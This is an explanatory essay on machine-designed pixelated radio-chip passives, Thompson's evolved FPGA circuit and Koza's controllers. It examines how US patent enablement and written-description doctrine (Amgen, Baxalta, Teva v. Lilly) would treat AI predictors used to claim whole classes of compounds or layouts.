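A radio chip has transistors, which amplify the signal, and passive metal structures, which filter it, split it or pass it from one transistor to the next with little loss. Engineers usually build the passive structures from familiar shapes such as spirals and strips, then adjust the dimensions. In December 2024 Emir Ali Karahan, Zheng Liu, Aggraj Gupta and colleagues at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras published a method in *Nature Communications* that doesn't need a familiar shape. An article from DeepLearning.AI, *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*, describes the steps:

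1. The researchers divided patches of chip 200 to 500 micrometres wide into square tiles, each either metal or bare. A patch 300 micrometres wide has 15 by 15 tiles, which allows about 5 × 10⁶⁷ layouts.
2. They used simulation software to calculate how sample layouts respond to radio signals: how much of a signal bounces back, how much comes out at each port, and how much radiates away.
3. They trained a neural network for each patch size to predict this response from the pattern of tiles.
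4. An optimiser generated 4,000 random layouts, kept those whose predicted response came closest to the target, altered them at random to make 4,000 more, and repeated the process.

The method designed a structure 300 micrometres wide in about six minutes, compared with 21 days for traditional methods. The researchers fabricated some of the designs, and the chips performed much as the networks had predicted.

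An earlier paper from the Princeton group, *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023), gives measurements for a complete amplifier in which software drew the metal network at the output. The amplifier delivered about 47 to 89 milliwatts between 30 and 94 GHz, at 16 to 24.7 percent efficiency.

Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work, told The Engineer that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better". He added that the software also produces faulty designs, which human designers still have to correct.

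Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi at the University of Southern California get similar results without a neural network. As Gruet (2026) explains in *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*, their program starts from a recognisable shape such as a spiral and adds or removes tiles at random. After each change it runs a full simulation and undoes the change if performance did not improve. The program handles up to seven stacked layers of metal, while the Princeton work used one. Chenna estimates that simulating enough of these multilayer designs to train a network would take decades. Tower Semiconductor has made the chips with its standard process, and the power amplifiers exceeded 30 percent efficiency.

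The USC search is not opaque. Anyone who reads the program's log can see that a tile stayed because it improved the simulated performance. Chenna and Hashemi still can't explain why the finished shapes work so well, but patent law doesn't require them to.

### How much people can find out afterwards

Sengupta's remark may reflect how little research had been done, since he and a student wrote in November 2026 that how these structures work "has received little study". In their paper, *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* (Zhou and Sengupta, 2026), they gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 layouts as rows of text characters and asked it to describe an equivalent circuit for each, made of ordinary parts such as capacitors and inductors. Without a calculator or simulator, the model traced the connections correctly in all 22 layouts, but it placed features of the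 response about 16 percent too low in frequency and guessed the intended operating frequency for only three of eight optimised designs.

The researchers then gave the model seven designs that had missed their specifications. It could change at most 12 tiles and run five simulations on each. It improved all seven and brought five within specification. In one, it identified a slab of metal as a capacitor plate connected only to ground, and moved the slab onto the signal path by changing two tiles. The model predicted that the loss would fall from 0.80 to 0.42 decibels, and the simulator gave 0.46. Zhou and Sengupta didn't compare the model with a simple trial-and-error search under the same limits, so the five repairs are weak evidence of understanding. The prediction for the two-tile edit is better evidence, because the model gave a reason and a predicted loss before the simulation.

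*Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design* (Zhou, Bannister and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that passes signals up to 7 GHz and suppresses those above 9.5 GHz. The researchers mapped its electric field by scanning a glass probe over it. At frequencies the filter passes, the field followed a continuous metal path from input to output, as in an ordinary transmission line. Near the cutoff, standing waves appeared that resembled those in a coupled-line filter, a type engineers know well.

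An applicant can leave such findings out of a patent, and should probably keep them out of the claims. Joyce Cortright lost a claim to a baldness treatment because she had written an unproven mechanism into it. A claim that includes an equivalent circuit could fail for the same reason if the circuit puts features at the wrong frequency.

Some machine-designed circuits are readable from the start. *TACS-RF* (Nagulu, 2026) describes a language-model agent that designed a transmitter from standard blocks such as oscillators, amplifiers and a frequency doubler. Xu, Zha and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale data-driven inverse EM design based on metacircuit-embedded surface*, keep one metal shape fixed and vary the components inside it, so 14 numbers describe each design. An applicant could claim those designs by their component values.

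### What a simulator gives the reader

An engineer who receives a circuit layout can check most of the results promised in a patent before making anything, whereas a chemist who reads K's formula has to make K and put it in salt water to learn whether it protects steel. The engineer can use a field simulator, which divides the structure into small pieces and solves Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism, across them. The simulator needs the geometry and materials, but nothing from the neural network that proposed the layout.

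This matters because the networks make mistakes. The predictor in *Machine Learning Assisted Inverse Design of Pixelated mmWave Patch Antennas* (2026) had an average error of 0.72 GHz in the resonant frequency of its test layouts. The researchers simulated four finished antenna designs in commercial software, and three came within 0.2 GHz of the predicted frequency and 1.5 decibels of the predicted depth. A reader who repeated the simulations would find out which design fell outside those limits.

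The check is less independent if the reader uses the same simulator and assumptions that produced the training data. If the inventor assumed the wrong thickness for an insulating layer, the network and the simulator would give the same wrong answer. Checking with a second program or a measurement would be more informative. *Multiport Analytical Pixel Electromagnetic Simulator (MAPES)* (2025) reports a fast simulator whose results for pixelated filters agree well with those of a commercial program and with measurements.

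Simulation also puts an applicant in a stronger position if nobody has built the circuit. Japan lets an applicant rely on a prediction when skilled people already accept such predictions in place of tests. Engineers probably accept field simulation for passive metal structures, and Zhou and Sengupta scored all their designs that way. In the United States, a simulated result is easier to defend than the "respectable guesses" the Federal Circuit rejected in *Rasmusson*, because it rests on physical laws nobody disputes. The applicant should still label the result as simulated. A measurement is much safer for a whole amplifier, because the amplifier's output also depends on transistors and heat, which a field simulator doesn't cover.

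The reader needs more than a picture of black and white squares. Zhou and Sengupta had to specify the size and spacing of the tiles, how far neighbours overlap, the metal and ground layers, and where the signal and ground connections sit. In the Chalmers filter, some tiles on the main signal path meet only at their corners, so the researchers overlapped the tiles by 10 percent to ensure contact. A reader who copied the squares from a patent figure without this overlap might break the path.

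Foundries usually supply the details of their layers under confidentiality agreements, so a chip inventor may be unable to publish them. In *White Consolidated Industries v. Vega Servo-Control* (1983), the Federal Circuit invalidated a patent on a machine-tool control system that relied on a program its owner kept as a trade secret. Writing a substitute would have taken one and a half to two years. A chip inventor with this problem could add a worked version of the circuit on a material anyone can buy. The Chalmers filter, for example, sits on a commercial circuit board.

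### Thompson's circuit

Field simulation works because the layout and materials contain nearly everything that affects the result. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex produced a circuit whose drawing left out something essential. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes his experiment on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells a user configures by loading bits into its memory. Thompson used 100 of the chip's 4,096 cells, and 1,800 bits set their functions and connections.

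The task was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The circuit had no clock and no outside components, and each cell reacted in a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times shorter than the tones' periods. Thompson started with 50 random configurations, loaded each into the real chip and scored how differently the chip responded to the two tones. The program bred the next 50 mainly from the highest-scoring configurations, with random changes. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit held a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

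Thompson then looked for cells he could freeze without harming the circuit, and found that only 32 cells mattered. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet freezing one of them severely damaged performance. He suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power wiring or electromagnetic coupling. The unconnected tiles in the Chalmers filter may also affect its signal, but a field simulator includes them automatically. Ordinary logic diagrams leave out the interactions Thompson described.

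The circuit worked perfectly only over the range of about 10 °C in which it had evolved, with the chip's case at about 31 °C. At 23.5 °C and at 43 °C its output flickered for one of the tones. When Thompson loaded the same configuration into a different block of 100 cells on the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent. He suspected that the circuit would also have problems on other chips of the same model, since no two are exactly alike.

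Suppose he had filed a patent claiming this configuration on any chip of that model, and had printed all 1,800 bits. A reader could copy the bits exactly onto another such chip and still get a circuit that misbehaved, with no simulation to explain why. The claim would therefore cover more than the specification enabled.

Thompson's results suggest that a better disclosure would include all 50 configurations in the final population, which total only 90,000 bits. When he moved the population to the new cells, a configuration that had not been the best in the old location came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score. Each test takes five seconds, so a reader could try all 50 in about four minutes. If none worked, the reader could resume the evolution. Thompson's population recovered perfect performance after 100 more generations, which would take roughly seven hours of unattended testing.

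A court might well accept that much experimentation under the *Wands* factors, since it is automatic and has a clear test for success. But Thompson moved the population only between two blocks of cells on one chip, so he would need trials on other chips. He would also do better to claim the procedure for adapting the population to a chip than to claim the winning configuration.

### Tolerances, process and temperature

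Thompson planned to test each configuration on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. For a pixelated filter, an applicant can calculate most of the equivalent information.

| What the applicant should disclose | Pixelated filter | Thompson's circuit |
|---|---|---|
| The design | Tile pattern, tile size, overlap and connections | All 1,800 bits, including those for cells that seem to do nothing |
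| The hardware | Thickness and electrical properties of each layer | Chip model, position of the 100 cells and settings of the unused ones |
| Variation between copies | Simulated response at the limits of the manufacturing process | Measurements on several chips |
| Temperature and supply | Little, unless the filter gets hot | The tested range of temperature and voltage |
| How the reader can check | Simulate, then build | Load the bits and test |

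For the filter, the applicant could pick four quantities that vary in production, such as tile width, metal thickness, insulator thickness and the insulator's dielectric constant. Simulating every combination of their lowest and highest values takes 16 runs, plus one for the intended values. *Inverse Design of Electromagnetic Structures via Local Geometry Parameterization* (2026) reports that one kind of tile-flipping search needed 250 to 500 simulations and 6 to 10 hours per design. At that speed, 17 runs would take less than an hour.

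The results should determine the numbers in the claim. The Chalmers filter loses less than 0.36 decibels across its passband. If ordinary variation raised the loss to 0.5 decibels in some copies, a claim to "less than 0.36" would cover filters that a reader could make only by luck, while a claim to "less than 1" would be safe. The FAMU-FSU College of Engineering, in *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design*, describes similar devices as performing well despite small manufacturing variations, but a patent should include the size of those variations.

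A layout can also perform well in simulation but be impossible to manufacture. *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion* (Dreossi, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) describes using a generative model to replace a filter whose gaps broke the manufacturer's rules. The applicant should name the manufacturing process and its minimum widths and gaps, so that readers know whether their factory can make the design.

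Heat matters more for amplifiers. *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers* (2026) describes an amplifier that has a pixelated output network and delivers about 25 watts. A patent on such a device should state how the inventors cooled it and the temperature at which they took their measurements.

### Koza's controllers and the "predictable" label

Patents on designs evolved in software are older than pixelated chips. In January 2005 the USPTO granted US 6,847,851 to Martin Keane, John Koza and Matthew Streeter for controllers found by genetic programming, a technique that evolves formulas and circuits. A controller keeps a machine at a target, as cruise control does for a car's speed. The most common kind, called PID, combines the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, and an engineer must choose how much weight to give each.

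The patent covers improved rules for choosing those weights, and controllers with other structures. The evolved rules are formulas with numerical constants. An engineer measures a few properties of the machine and puts them into the formula to get the settings. Nobody has to know why the search arrived at a particular constant, and anyone can simulate the resulting controller. Koza's formulas teach more than a tile pattern does because one formula gives settings for many machines.

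Courts have traditionally been generous to electrical inventions. In *In re Fisher* (1970), a case about hormones, the court gave the reason: an engineer who has one example can predict how variations will perform "by resort to known scientific laws." That generosity has limits. In *Automotive Technologies v. BMW* (2007), a patent on side-impact crash sensors described a mechanical sensor in detail but an electronic one only in a short passage with a rough diagram. The Federal Circuit held the claims covering both invalid because the patent did not teach readers how to make the electronic sensor.

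The reasoning in *Fisher* fits a single pixelated layout well, because Maxwell's equations are known scientific laws that a reader can apply to the layout in minutes. It fits badly once the claim covers variations. If an applicant claimed every working layout within 12 tile changes of an 18-by-18 design, the reader would face more than 10²¹ candidates. The reader could use the laws to check any one of them, but only with a separate simulation, and could not use them to decide which ones to try.

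Judges could therefore go wrong by treating "electronics" as one field with one level of predictability. The predictability of these layouts may also be changing. In Zhou and Sengupta's repair experiment, the language model correctly predicted whether an edit would raise or lower the loss in 21 of 26 cases. If engineers come to use such models routinely, skilled people will foresee more, and later applicants may need to explain less. An applicant filing now should simulate the variations it wants to cover and include the results.

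## Claiming a whole class of products

A patent on compound K alone is easy to write and easy to avoid. A rival can lengthen one of K's side chains by a carbon atom, check that the new compound still protects steel, and sell it. Inventors therefore like to add genus claims, which cover a whole class of products. An inventor who doesn't know why K works can still patent K, but will have trouble claiming the whole class, because the description then has to help readers tell the members that work from the ones that don't.

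### From lamp filaments to antibodies

William Sawyer and Albon Man made an electric lamp with a filament of carbonised paper, but their patent claimed filaments of any carbonised fibrous or textile material. Thomas Edison, whose lamps used bamboo, had examined about 6,000 plants and found only a few that worked, because their fibres ran nearly parallel and gave an even carbon. In *The Incandescent Lamp Patent* (1895), the Supreme Court held Sawyer and Man's claim invalid. It added that if "some general quality" ran through all fibrous materials and made them specially fit for lamps, its discoverer might have earned a claim to them all.

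Parallel fibres are a good example of what the law asks for. A lamp maker could see them under a microscope and choose a plant by them, without knowing why they helped. Lawyers call a stated link between a structural feature and an effect a structure-function correlation. Inventors usually find such a link by understanding the mechanism, but they can state one without understanding it.

The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in a 1928 case about starch glue. Lee (2024), in *Enablement and Written Description Beyond the Protein Folding Horizon*, notes that the patentee had described a key ingredient by its use or function instead of its physical or chemical properties, leaving readers to rely on "elaborate experimentation".

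*Ariad v. Eli Lilly* (2010) applies the idea to written description. The inventors had found that a protein called NF-κB helps drive harmful responses to infection, and they claimed methods of reducing its activity in cells by any means. They suggested three kinds of molecule but reported no experiment in which one worked, and they lost. The full Federal Circuit held that an applicant who claims a class must describe a representative number of its members or the structural features they share. Dinsmore's *Teva v. Lilly* explains that the description must let a skilled person recognise the members.

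A long list of examples doesn't necessarily represent the whole class. In *AbbVie v. Janssen* (2014), the patents described about 300 antibodies against IL-12, a protein involved in psoriasis. These all descended from one parent and closely resembled each other, while the rival's antibody shared only about half of the relevant sequence with them. The Federal Circuit held the claims invalid. The court accepted that applicants may define a class by its function if a "reasonable structure-function correlation" appears in the specification or was already known in the field at filing. But AbbVie had changed amino acids by trial and error and had no such correlation.

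The patents at issue in *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* (2023) claimed every antibody that binds to particular spots on the protein PCSK9 and stops it from attaching to LDL receptors. PCSK9 hinders the body from clearing LDL cholesterol. The specification gave the amino acid sequences of 26 such antibodies and two methods of finding more. One was to generate antibodies in the laboratory and test them. The other was to swap amino acids in a known antibody for similar ones and test the results.

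The Supreme Court called these methods "research assignments" and unanimously held the claims invalid, though nobody disputed that Amgen had enabled the 26 antibodies it identified. Justice Gorsuch compared Amgen to someone who finds 26 combinations that open a lock with 100 tumblers, claims every combination that opens it, and tells others to try combinations at random and record the ones that work.

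Lee reads the decision as testing whether readers would have to experiment with potentially every member of the class, which seems too strict. The justices agreed with Amgen that enablement does not depend on the total time needed to make everything in the claim. They also repeated that a few examples can be enough if the inventor discloses a general quality of the class. But that quality has to let readers "reliably" make and use all of what the patent claims, "not merely a subset".

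Four months later, the Federal Circuit applied *Amgen* in *Baxalta v. Genentech* (2023). Baxalta claimed every antibody that binds to a certain clotting protein and makes it more active. The claim covered millions of antibodies, and Baxalta disclosed the sequences of eleven. Only about 1.6 percent of the antibodies its scientists screened had worked. The judges observed that the patent did not identify a "common structural (or other) feature" that distinguished the antibodies that worked from those that did not, or explain why the eleven worked and the others failed.

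This is very different from the driven-well case, where it didn't matter that Nelson Green couldn't explain how his well worked. The judges in *Baxalta* did not require a mechanism either, but in place of one Baxalta offered only examples and a way to look for more.

### A known class put to a new use

In April 2026 the Federal Circuit upheld Teva's patent claims involving a very large class of antibodies. According to Fish & Richardson's *Teva v. Lilly*, the claims cover treating headache by giving a person an effective amount of a human or humanised antibody that blocks CGRP, a small protein involved in migraine. Scientists make a humanised antibody by altering one from an animal, usually a mouse, to resemble a human one. The claims include no antibody sequences. A jury had awarded Teva $177 million against Eli Lilly, but the trial judge had held that the patents met neither the enablement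 nor the written description requirement.

The Federal Circuit reversed. Venable's *Federal Circuit Clarifies Written Description and Enablement Standards for Method-of-Treatment Patent Claims* (2026) explains that the judges distinguished *Amgen* because Teva claimed a use of the class rather than the class itself. Antibodies that block CGRP were already well known, and Teva's contribution was using them to treat headache.

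Cooley's *What Teva v. Eli Lilly Means for Written Description and Enablement* (2026) describes two older cases behind this reasoning. In *In re Herschler* (1979), the inventor used a solvent to carry steroids through the skin, and one example steroid was enough because chemists already knew the steroids. In *UroPep v. Eli Lilly* (2017), the patentee claimed treating an enlarged prostate with members of a known class of drugs, and Lilly lost that case too.

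Hughes (2026), in *Be careful what you wish for*, called the *Teva* decision a "remarkable departure" from what people expected after *Amgen*. Lilly asked all the judges of the Federal Circuit to rehear the case. According to Fed Circuit Blog, its questions included whether "adding functional method-of-use limitations to otherwise nonenabled genus claims" makes the claims enabled, and whether examples from outside the claimed class can represent that class.

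Amgen and Sanofi, who had opposed each other in the Supreme Court three years earlier, jointly supported the request, according to Law360's *Amgen, Sanofi Team Up To Urge En Banc Antibody IP Review*. The Federal Circuit refused it in autumn 2026. One judge dissented because the holding "creates confusion" about enablement for method claims, according to Law360's *Eli Lilly Loses Full Fed. Circ. Bid*. In October, Teva and Eli Lilly were still arguing in Massachusetts over whether to hold a new trial on validity, Law360's *Teva, Eli Lilly Spar Over Possible New Drug Patent Trial* reports.

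A method claim can still be invalid. In *Wyeth v. AstraZeneca*, the July 2026 decision about projected doses, the Federal Circuit upheld a ruling that set aside a $107.5 million verdict over the cancer drug Tagrisso. Wyeth had also claimed a treatment that used a class of compounds. But its claims included doses for patients, and it had only laboratory data to support them, according to National Law Review's *Federal Circuit Finds Method-of-Treatment Claims Including In Vivo Dosing Limitations* (2026). Readers of Wyeth's patent had to work out the doses themselves, while readers of Teva's patent could rely on what the field knew about the antibodies.

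Suppose a model predicts that an established family of food preservatives stops rust. The firm could cite *Teva* to support a claim to using the family on steel, because chemists already know the members and how to make them. It would still have to test enough of them to show that the effect extends across the family. The firm could rely on *Teva* much less for K's relatives if a generator invented them and nobody has made them.

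### Whether a predictor can be the correlation

The firm cannot name a shared feature that makes K's relatives work, but it has a predictor that is often right about them. The firm could give readers the trained predictor and claim every relative that works. As of late 2025, Venable's *AI and Enablement After Amgen v. Sanofi* (2025) and IPWatchdog's *Is AI the Answer for Meeting Patent Enablement Requirements?* reported no known court decision on whether AI can support a broad claim in this way, and the outcome in *Teva* and *Wyeth* did not depend on that question.

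The firm has a decent argument. The judges in *AbbVie* asked for a reasonable correlation between structure and function, and a predictor estimates function from structure. A correlation need not come with an explanation. Lee points out that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, often predicts a protein's folded shape about as well as an experiment would, though nobody fully understands how proteins fold. The words "or other" in *Baxalta* also leave room for a distinguishing feature that is not a visible piece of structure.

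The law also allows claims that require readers to do some screening. In *In re Angstadt* (1976), the application gave 40 working examples from a large class of catalysts. The court allowed the claim even though some catalysts in the class did not work and readers would have to test others.

Lee imagines an application that discloses 26 antibodies the inventors made and tested, claims 300 more that have passed only a simulation, and discloses the criteria the software used to choose them. Lee expects such a claim to satisfy *Amgen*, because the class is small and the criteria guide the reader. Bargmann and Bohrer, whose 2025 article IPWatchdog summarises, go further and argue that tools like AlphaFold 3 can predict many variants from one known sequence, and so remove the undue experimentation that defeated Amgen's claims.

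That overstates what a structure model does. The model may correctly show an antibody bound to PCSK9, but the claim also requires the antibody to block the LDL receptor, which a reader would have to confirm separately. Venable more practically advises applicants to include a worked example in which the AI finds another member of the class, rather than merely assert that it could.

IPWatchdog objects that screening by software may only be a faster version of the trial and error that the Supreme Court rejected in Amgen. The reader still makes compounds and tests them, and the predictor only changes the order of testing. But Amgen's readers had to search at random, and I think a predictor can help a great deal with some classes of products.

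 How much it helps depends on how many tests a reader needs for each success, and a patent can report that number.

A harder objection for the firm is that a score doesn't give readers a shared feature to recognise. A lamp maker who knew that Edison's fibres were parallel knew what to look for in the next plant. A predictor only returns a number for each compound, and a chemist who has scored a thousand of them may still be unable to say what the good ones have in common. A rival who wants to stay outside the patent can't tell from reading it which compounds to avoid and has to run the software.

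If a program counts as a correlation, almost any list can also pass for one. A program that returns "yes" for Amgen's 26 antibodies and "no" for everything else would link structure to function without adding any information. After *AbbVie*, a court that accepted predictors would probably want evidence that they had been accurate on compounds as far from K as the claim extends.

The correlation also has to be in the specification or known in the field on the filing date. If the firm files with a poor predictor, makes 2,000 relatives over the next three years and trains an excellent predictor on the results, the new predictor comes too late to supply the correlation.

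Lee also doubts whether the law should reward large-scale prediction, even when it is accurate. Suppose a computer writes a recipe for each of 10,000 antibodies and simulates them all binding to a target. At 99.9 percent reliability, about ten would fail. Lee is more concerned that the applicant has done little work, that perhaps only one of the antibodies will ever become a drug, and that the patent would keep others from finding out whether one of the other 9,999 is better for some patients. But Lee accepts that an inventor who had to make and test every member of the class might not bother to invent.

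### A million relatives of compound K

Suppose the firm draws K's core with slots for other chemical groups, which allows 1,000,000 compounds. Of these, 20,000 would halve the corrosion of steel, though nobody knows which. The firm's predictor has a recall of 70 percent and a false-positive rate of 2 percent:

- It flags 14,000 of the 20,000 compounds that work (0.70 × 20,000).
- It also flags 19,600 of the 980,000 that don't (0.02 × 980,000).
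- That makes 33,600 flagged compounds, of which about 42 percent work, so a reader needs about 2.4 tests per success.
- It misses 6,000 compounds that work.

A reader who picked compounds at random would need 50 tests per success, not far from the 60 or so that Baxalta's screening took. With the predictor, whose precision is 42 percent, the reader's success rate is about the same as in Wands, where four of the nine antibody-producing cell lines that Wands analysed in detail (44 percent) met his claim. The predictor's precision therefore gives the firm a good case that the experimentation is not undue.

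Whether the patent enables the full scope of the claim depends on the predictor's recall. Nobody has to make all 20,000 compounds, but the patent should enable readers to make any of them, and the predictor wrongly rejects 6,000. Those 6,000 are among 966,400 rejected compounds, so finding them would take about 161 tests per success, about three times as many as with no predictor. The 14,000 it does find look like the "subset" the justices said was not enough.

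It also matters which compounds the predictor misses. If they are scattered, each a small change away from a compound the predictor flags, a chemist would probably find many of them by varying the successes, and a judge might overlook the gap. If they all belong to one family that the training data left out, the firm has claimed a family it can tell readers nothing about, and a rival who sells a member of that family will argue this in court.

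The firm can choose how to word the claim, and each wording moves the problem somewhere else.

| What the firm claims | Compounds covered | Tests per success | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every relative of K that halves corrosion | 20,000 | 2.4 for the 14,000 flagged, about 161 for the rest | The predictor doesn't lead readers to 6,000 members |
| Every relative the predictor flags | 33,600 | 2.4 | 19,600 members don't work |
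| Every flagged relative that halves corrosion | 14,000 | 2.4 | Readers must run the model to learn what the claim covers, and rivals may sell the 6,000 it misses |
| 100 relatives the firm has made and tested successfully | 100 | 1 | A rival can easily find another |

The second wording is the worst. *Atlas Powder* allows a claim to include some members that don't work, but most members of this class don't. The third wording fits what the firm can teach and might well satisfy enablement, since a patient reader could find every member by testing the flagged compounds. Written description is less certain, because a judge would have to accept a score as a way of recognising members, and defining a class by a score looks arbitrary to a chemist.

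The firm can also lower the predictor's threshold. If this raised recall to 95 percent and the false-positive rate to 15 percent, the predictor would flag 166,000 compounds. A reader would need about 8.7 tests per success but would miss only 1,000 working members. For the broadest wording, that is probably better than 2.4 tests per success and 6,000 misses, because courts accept routine testing more readily than gaps in the claim.

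In practice the firm doesn't know any of these totals. Recall is harder to measure than precision because the firm must also test compounds the predictor rejected. Only about six in a thousand of those work, so a sample of 500 would yield about three successes. That is too few for a good estimate, but it might reveal a family of working compounds that the model misses. Few companies would pay for 500 tests they expect to fail, but an applicant who wants to rely on a predictor for a whole class should probably run them, because the challenger's experts will test rejected compounds too.

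Lemley and Sherkow, two law professors whose proposal Lee discusses, suggest that applicants instead claim a "means" for performing a function, which is easier. American law allows such claims but limits them to the structures in the specification and their equivalents. The firm could claim a means for halving corrosion and list its 100 tested compounds. Lee worries that applicants with good software would pad such lists with hundreds of simulated compounds they never intend to use, just so the claim covers more equivalents. Paul Morgan, commenting on the IPWatchdog article, warns that judges may think less of a patent if a lawsuit turns up AI-generated examples that don't work.

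### When every reader has the model

So far the firm has supplied the predictor. Suppose instead that equally good public models were already routine in corrosion laboratories when it filed. A specification may leave out what skilled people already know, so the firm would no longer have to teach readers how to choose which relatives to test. The field would also count as more predictable under the *Wands* factors. Lee expects courts to recognise this, and quotes 1999 USPTO guidance that allows less specific descriptions in fields with more skill and knowledge.

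The models must be ordinary tools by the filing date, not just exist. Teva's patents date back to 2005 and 2006, and Lilly argued in the US District Court for the District of Massachusetts that nobody could then predict an antibody's function from its sequence. Teva disputed this, but neither side could have relied on software from 2024. IPWatchdog's article notes that AlphaFold 3 appeared less than a year after the *Amgen* decision, in which the justices heard that scientists could not determine a three-dimensional structure from a sequence. AlphaFold 3 would not have helped Amgen, whose applications went back to about 2008.

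Evidence from after the filing date can still hurt a patentee. In 2017, in an earlier round of the Amgen dispute, the Federal Circuit held that the trial judge was wrong to exclude evidence of antibodies that other people made after Amgen's filing date. Goodwin's *Amgen Seeks En Banc Consideration* (2017) explains that such antibodies can show that the patentee's examples did not represent the class. If a better model in 2030 found the 6,000 relatives that the firm's predictor missed, a challenger could use them in the same way.

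The firm might invoke the rule on after-arising technology, under which a patent need not describe or enable things that nobody knew of when the inventor filed. In *Novartis v. Torrent* (2025), the claims covered giving two heart drugs in combination. Researchers later discovered a way to join the drugs in a single complex, and the Federal Circuit held that the patent was not invalid for failing to describe that complex. MSN Pharmaceuticals, a generic drug maker in the dispute, petitioned the Supreme Court, and Gibson Dunn's *Federal Circuit Update (November 2025)* lists an MSN petition among those the Court denied.

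The rule would probably not help the firm much. The complex was a later improvement on something Novartis had fully described. The 6,000 relatives would all be in the firm's drawing from the start, and a chemist could have made many of them on the filing date by ordinary methods. But nobody had found out that they worked, and a claim to the working members needs that information.

Better models available to readers also make it easier to argue that inventions are obvious. A commenter on IPWatchdog's article argued that if an idea plus an AI engine is enough to enable a class, it is also enough to make the class obvious, so patentees should be careful about making that argument. The challenger in *Teva* faced the same tension. Lilly had already defeated Teva's patents on the antibodies themselves by arguing that they were obvious, which meant arguing that skilled people could readily make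 them. Dinsmore calls the case a cautionary tale about then arguing that the patents don't teach people how to make them.

The applicant is at the same disadvantage as with published crystal predictions, because a challenger needs to show only that one member of the class was obvious. If a public predictor had 42 percent precision, someone who tested ten compounds it flagged would have a better than 99 percent chance of at least one success. That could make the class obvious if K's core was already known as a rust inhibitor. The same predictor's 70 percent recall might still not be enough to enable the class.

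A predictor therefore helps most with a class claim when only the firm has it. If the firm trained the model on its own unpublished measurements, the ordinary chemist couldn't have used it to find K's relatives, so the model doesn't make them obvious. But when the firm files, it must then give readers the model in a form they can run, and so lose any advantage of keeping it private.

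## Turning a model's predictions into a rule people can state

The firm with compound K could give readers a rule, such as "the compounds that work have a sulfur atom next to the ring nitrogen", instead of its predictor. Researchers can extract such a rule from a trained model in several ways, all of which sometimes produce a false one.

### Finding the part that drives a prediction

The simplest method is to change a molecule a little at a time and see how its score changes. Suppose K has a ring containing a nitrogen atom, a sulfur atom attached beside the nitrogen, an unbranched chain of eight carbon atoms, and a small methyl group. The predictor scores K at 0.91. Without the methyl group the score is 0.90, without the chain it is 0.34, and with oxygen in place of the sulfur it is 0.12. The chemist can conclude that the score depends mainly on the sulfur and the chain. She should be a little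 wary of this conclusion, because a molecule with a piece missing may be unlike anything in the training data, and the predictor may score it badly for that reason alone.

A large molecule has too many possible cuts to try them all, so Monte Carlo tree search tries sequences of cuts and concentrates on those that keep the predictor's score high. It returns a small piece that the predictor still rates as active, which chemists call a rationale.

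Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues used this method in a 2023 study, *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*. The Collins laboratory had used a neural network to find a single antibiotic, halicin, in 2020, and the researchers now wanted to find a class. They tested whether each of 39,312 compounds stopped *Staphylococcus aureus* from growing and whether it harmed human cells. They then trained graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, on the results. They applied the networks to more than 12 million compounds, according to Nature's briefing on the study, *'Explainable' AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (2023).

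The researchers kept the compounds with high predicted activity and low predicted toxicity, extracted rationales, and grouped the compounds that shared one. They obtained and tested 283 compounds, and active ones were more common in these groups. Two of the best belonged to one class and shared a core of two rings joined by a short chain, with a chlorine atom on one ring. This class worked against drug-resistant *S. aureus* and against enterococci that resist the antibiotic vancomycin, and the bacteria developed little resistance to it. In mice with skin or thigh infections, it cut the number of bacteria about tenfold.

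The rationales helped to find the class, but they did not show how it kills bacteria. Separate experiments showed that the compounds disturb the electrochemical gradient across the bacterial membrane. The Collins Lab has also had to identify targets by experiment in its other searches. Its *Harnessing AI to discover & design novel antibiotics* describes one example, a compound active against gonorrhoea that blocks the enzyme alanine racemase.

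When an applicant claims a whole class of compounds, how reliably the rule predicts activity matters more than the mechanism. Compounds with a certain core may be active more often than others and still be mostly inactive. A claim to every compound with that core could therefore cover many inactive ones, and the applicant would have to narrow it by testing which other groups the molecule can have and remain active.

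### Fitting a simple rule to the scores

Another method approximates the whole predictor rather than explaining individual molecules. The chemist scores many compounds with the predictor, then fits a short formula or a decision tree (a sequence of yes-or-no questions) to the scores. The resulting rule might be that a compound scores well if it has the sulfur atom beside the nitrogen and an unbranched chain of six to ten carbons.

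The usual measure of such a rule is fidelity, the share of compounds on which the rule and the predictor agree, but it can be very misleading. The firm's predictor flagged 33,600 of K's 1,000,000 relatives. Suppose the rule covers 12,000 compounds, of which the predictor flagged 10,800. The two disagree on 1,200 compounds that only the rule covers and 22,800 that only the predictor flagged, so fidelity is 97.6 percent. Yet the rule leaves out about two thirds of the compounds the predictor flagged, and a rule that rejected every compound would score 96.6 percent.

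Leaving those out may not matter much for a claim, because a firm doesn't have to claim everything that works. The bigger problem is that fidelity measures how closely the rule matches the predictor, and only 42 percent of the predictor's picks protect steel, so a perfectly faithful rule would repeat its mistakes.

### Reading the internal features of a model

Molecule-editing and rule-fitting use only the predictor's inputs and outputs. A third method examines the numbers inside the predictor. Researchers have used it most on protein language models, which learn from millions of amino acid sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. While such a model processes a protein, it represents each amino acid as a list of numbers. Each number helps encode many properties, so people can rarely tell what any one number means.

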